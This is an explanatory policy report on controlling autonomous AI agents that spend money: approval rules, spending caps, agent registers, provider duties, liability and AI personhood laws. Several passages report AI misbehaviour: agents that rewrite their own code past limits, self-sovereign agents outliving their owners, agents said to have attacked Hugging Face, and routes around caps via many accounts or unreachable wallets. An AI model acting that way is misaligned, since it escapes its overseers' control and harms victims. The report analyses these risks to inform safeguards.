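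Users approve nearly every request they see, so the owner should review only requests about new suppliers, changed bank details and orders over $1,000. There might be three or four of these a week, few enough to read properly.

Somebody also has to control changes to the rules. The kitchen manager uses the agent every day and would like fewer interruptions, so she should be able to tighten its limits but not loosen them. The owner should approve any looser limit in writing, with an end date, after a person has requested it and explained why. An outside accountant could review the list every quarter and whenever the software company changes the model. If the owner and the manager are the same person, this review matters more because nobody else will question a bad decision.

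Many of these limits barely reduce an agent's usefulness. Stix and colleagues suggest letting an email agent archive messages but not delete them, and letting it see when the user is busy but not why. Other limits do make the agent less useful. For example, the caterer's agent will miss bargains from suppliers that are not on the list.

### When limits cost money

Stix and colleagues expect such limits to erode because broader access will become more profitable as AI improves, and companies and governments that were careful at first will grant more of it to keep up with their rivals. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get, enough ability, access and resources to cause loss of control if anything went wrong. Bad aims or an ordinary malfunction could trigger it, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They call every deployment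 in that state "a roll of the dice" and think most paths from it eventually lead to loss of control.

Whether the safeguards would "eventually" fail depends on whether the risk falls over time. If the chance of disaster stays at 1% a year, the total chance over a century is about 63%. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds about 2%. Stix and colleagues recommend layers of testing, monitoring and emergency planning for this state, and good safeguards might make the risk fall in this way. Their argument is a strong reason to keep improving the safeguards, but it does not show that the safeguards will fail.

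Some limits also survive commercial pressure. Companies have long kept spending limits on their employees' cards because the company loses the money when somebody misuses one. The caterer has the same reason to limit its agent. Limits are less likely to last when somebody else would suffer the harm, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it. The law can strengthen those limits by making the deployer pay for the damage or by imposing the same limits on its competitors.

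How well such rules work depends on who gives the AI its resources. A careless user never looks at the settings. A profit-seeking firm loosens them whenever that is profitable. A committed believer thinks the AI deserves freedom, or that it should make the important decisions, and will make personal sacrifices to bring that about.

### Knowing whose agent it is

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in 2030 in which someone asks an AI to speed up their home internet. The AI starts 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one was responsible or who it was acting for.

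One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that AIs run but identifiable people own. A public register would list the owners and the company's digital keys. The AI in charge could issue more limited credentials to other agents, for example allowing one to read network settings and another to spend up to $100. A bank or seller would check each credential against the register in a fraction of a second, and investigators could later trace any action back to the owner. The register does not exist, but websites already prove their identity using similar technology.

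An entry in a register is little help if the owner has died or lost interest. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that credentials expire and that agents be required to "call home" regularly. An agent that lost contact with its owner would lose its authority, and businesses that applied the rules would refuse to deal with it. An agent set up to act for itself could not register.

Identifiers would help most with careless users if the software registered each agent automatically, because forgotten agents could then no longer trade. A firm would register if its bank and suppliers required it to, but it might spread its agents across many A-corps with few assets in each. The believer could register an agent in their own name and then let it do anything. Every credential would be valid, so the register would show who was responsible but would not prevent any of the agent's actions.

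### Spending caps and duties on providers

Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, reports that most agents with cryptocurrency wallets already have preset guardrails, such as spending limits and lists of approved actions. A spending limit matters more on these wallets than on a bank card, because nobody can reverse a blockchain payment. The limit must also be kept where the agent can't change it. A limit in the agent's own code would not stop a program like Automaton, which can rewrite most of its code while running.

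A default cap protects careless users without requiring their attention. Firms can raise their caps, and often should, because a steel buyer needs a higher limit than a caterer. A cap wouldn't stop a believer from topping up a cheap agent's wallet every week, because the $168 it needs is below any practical cap. Caps would do more to prevent an agent from growing. Renting 10,000 chips costs about $3.4 million a week, so an agent limited to $5,000 a week would need more than 670 separate accounts. To keep an owner from using multiple accounts to get around the cap, it would have to apply to the owner's total, which requires identifiers.

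The law could also require a person to approve some payments. Hale (2026), in *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, reports a comparable rule for employment in California, where AI alone can no longer discipline or fire workers. A similar rule for large payments would make a named person responsible for each one. It would suit firms best, because they keep records and have auditors who can check whether anyone reads the requests. It would not restrain the believer, who would approve every request.

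Cloud and payment companies could refuse suspicious customers. Besides identity checks on people who rent servers, Qu and colleagues suggest that providers watch for unusual patterns of automated renting, make fully automated use more expensive, and use tests that distinguish humans from machines. The patterns are hard to interpret because ordinary companies also use software that rents extra servers when their websites are busy. Charging more may work better, because a $200 deposit on each new automated account would raise an agent's first-week cost from $168 to $368 but add little to the costs of a company that kept its account for years.

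Such duties would help against a careless user's runaway agent, which the provider might detect before the user did. Providers have less reason to restrain a profitable business customer, so the law would have to penalise them for ignoring warning signs. The duties would also catch an agent with no human helper, which cannot use traditional financial services without a legal entity to sponsor it, according to *The Agent Economy* (2026). But a believer can sponsor the agent, or run it at home to avoid cloud companies.

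Qu and colleagues argue that centralised control affects how common self-sovereign agents are, but not whether they exist, because agents can spread across providers and countries. They are probably right, but reducing the number of agents is still valuable because it reduces fraud. An agent that pays more for each server can afford fewer copies of itself.

### Making the deployer pay

Wu writes that existing regulation can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys. Courts already treat people as responsible for AI. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge let a product liability suit proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide.

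Responsibility becomes less clear as the agent acts more independently. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who staffs a company with AI agents and leaves them unsupervised. An employer is normally liable for wrongs that employees commit at work, but the agents are not legal persons, so it may be difficult to hold the founder liable in the same way. Legislators could make deployers liable for an agent's actions as if they were the deployers' own.

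A firm that cares only about profit will keep a safeguard if

q × L > G

where G is what it would gain by removing the safeguard, q is the chance that removing it leads to harm for which the firm has to pay, and L is the amount it would pay. Suppose that a firm could save $200,000 a year by letting its agents work without approval, with a 1% chance of causing $50 million of damage. The expected cost is $500,000, so the firm keeps the safeguard. But if it has only $10 million, it can't lose more than that, the expected cost falls to $100,000, and it removes the safeguard. Compulsory insurance would correct this, because an insurer that had to cover the full damage would charge at least $500,000.

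Liability has less effect on careless users, who rarely think about lawsuits when they click "don't ask again". But it could protect them indirectly if it also applied to the companies that choose the default settings, as the draft SAFE AI Act would do for developers.

Qu and colleagues doubt that liability would deter the people who matter most, those who release a self-sovereign agent as an experiment, out of ideology or from malice. These people may not fear the law, especially if releasing an agent is cheap. Qu and colleagues also argue that liability works only if an identifiable owner remains accountable, and a self-sovereign agent can keep running after its owner has left or lost control. As the agent changes, tracing a particular harm to a human decision becomes harder. They conclude that regulation would reduce the number of law-abiding deployments but could not prevent anonymous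 ones.

An owner who leaves an agent running can still be liable, since the law can attach liability to the launch. Staying anonymous also makes it harder to attract money and users. The builders of Truth Terminal and Automaton publicised their work under their own names, which helped them attract both. The law can also pursue people who are easier to find, and Qu and colleagues themselves would preserve liability for anyone who materially enables or benefits from a deployment. The largest gifts would come from companies, which can be located and have assets.

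Deterring only some donors can still make a large difference. If liability stopped 80 of 100 people who each had an independent 1% chance of freeing a dangerous AI, the chance that at least one did so would fall from about 63% to about 18%. The real benefit would be smaller, because the people whom the law cannot deter are probably the most willing to free an AI. Liability may have almost no effect on a believer prepared to go to prison.

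### Should an AI be able to own anything?

At least nine US states have considered or passed laws declaring that AI can't be a legal person or be conscious, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for another in March 2026, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) suggests it went no further. AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) lists Tennessee's bill among the measures the governor signed, but The Regulatory Review still described it as pending in June.

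House Bill 469, before the Ohio Legislature, would bar AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers, and from owning or controlling property, including financial accounts. Fox News describes a Missouri bill that would also rule out corporate roles and ownership.

The sponsors' main practical concern is that people could blame an AI to avoid responsibility themselves. Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants courts to hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind" (Route Fifty, *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, gives the example of a self-driving car company that blames its AI for a crash (Kiowa County Press, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*).

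This is a good reason to stop firms from using an AI as a shield, but a ban on ownership would not take a wallet away from an agent, because whoever has the key can spend the money regardless of who legally owns it. A firm could also appoint a human director who signs whatever the AI recommends. The ban would make more difference to a believer who wanted courts and banks to recognise the AI's property. It could also close a possible loophole. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) finds that under existing US rules an AI cannot set up a corporation without legal persons to manage it, but might in theory create a partnership or limited liability company with no human members.

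The opposite approach is to give agents a limited legal status so that courts can act against them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares an ownerless agent to a ship. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay for the damage. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's working capital or "arrest" its software.

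Qu and colleagues consider a similar status, under which people could sue an agent, and the authorities could fine it and require it to carry insurance or post a bond. They warn that full personhood could become a liability shield, a problem that also worries Claggett and Maynard. They would therefore make the agent's money seizable and also keep the people behind it liable. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a comparable proposal for limited recognition that leaves humans ultimately liable, and notes that the European Union has withdrawn both its proposal for "electronic personhood" and its AI Liability Directive.

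Arbel and colleagues think ownership could also make agents behave better. An AI needs money and compute for almost any goal, so if its A-corp might lose them in court, the AI has a reason to obey the law even if it does not care about it. They add that an AI that secretly copied its weights elsewhere would have no A-corp, and legitimate sellers would be reluctant to rent it chips. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that assets could also serve as a reward, building on a pilot that donated money to a charity Claude chose.

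The threat of seizure works only if the agent has enough to lose. Suppose a fraud would bring in $50,000, with a 10% chance of getting caught and losing both the proceeds and a bond. The fraud pays on average unless the bond is above $450,000, far more than most agents could post. Courts must also be able to reach the money. A ship has to enter a port eventually, but an agent can keep its money where no court can take it. For example, a court would need the key to seize bitcoin, and Wu describes an experiment by the Bitcoin Policy Institute in which 36 leading models made financial decisions in 9,000 scenarios, and 79% chose bitcoin for long-term savings.

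A-corps could also worsen the problem they are meant to address. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to go bankrupt and well run ones to survive, which would favour AIs that are good at gathering and protecting resources. They would also give human owners limited liability to encourage registration, and a firm could exploit this by putting its riskiest agents in A-corps with almost no assets. Courts can sometimes make owners pay when they underfund a company, and Arbel and colleagues are open to unlimited liability if limited liability fails. Requiring minimum capital from the start would be safer.

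Ohio's bill would rule out this experiment, because an A-corp has AI managers. The Regulatory Review calls such laws premature and too categorical. A legislature can repeal a ban if a better system appears, but taking property away from thousands of AI-run companies would be harder once people depended on them. This favours caution about AI ownership for now. However, some agents already hold money that no human can reach, and a ban doesn't give victims anyone new to sue.

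A limited status might attract some believers who would otherwise seal an agent's key in a chip, because it would give them a legal way to let an AI run a business, with a registered owner and assets that a court could seize. Those who object to any human ownership of an AI would still refuse it.
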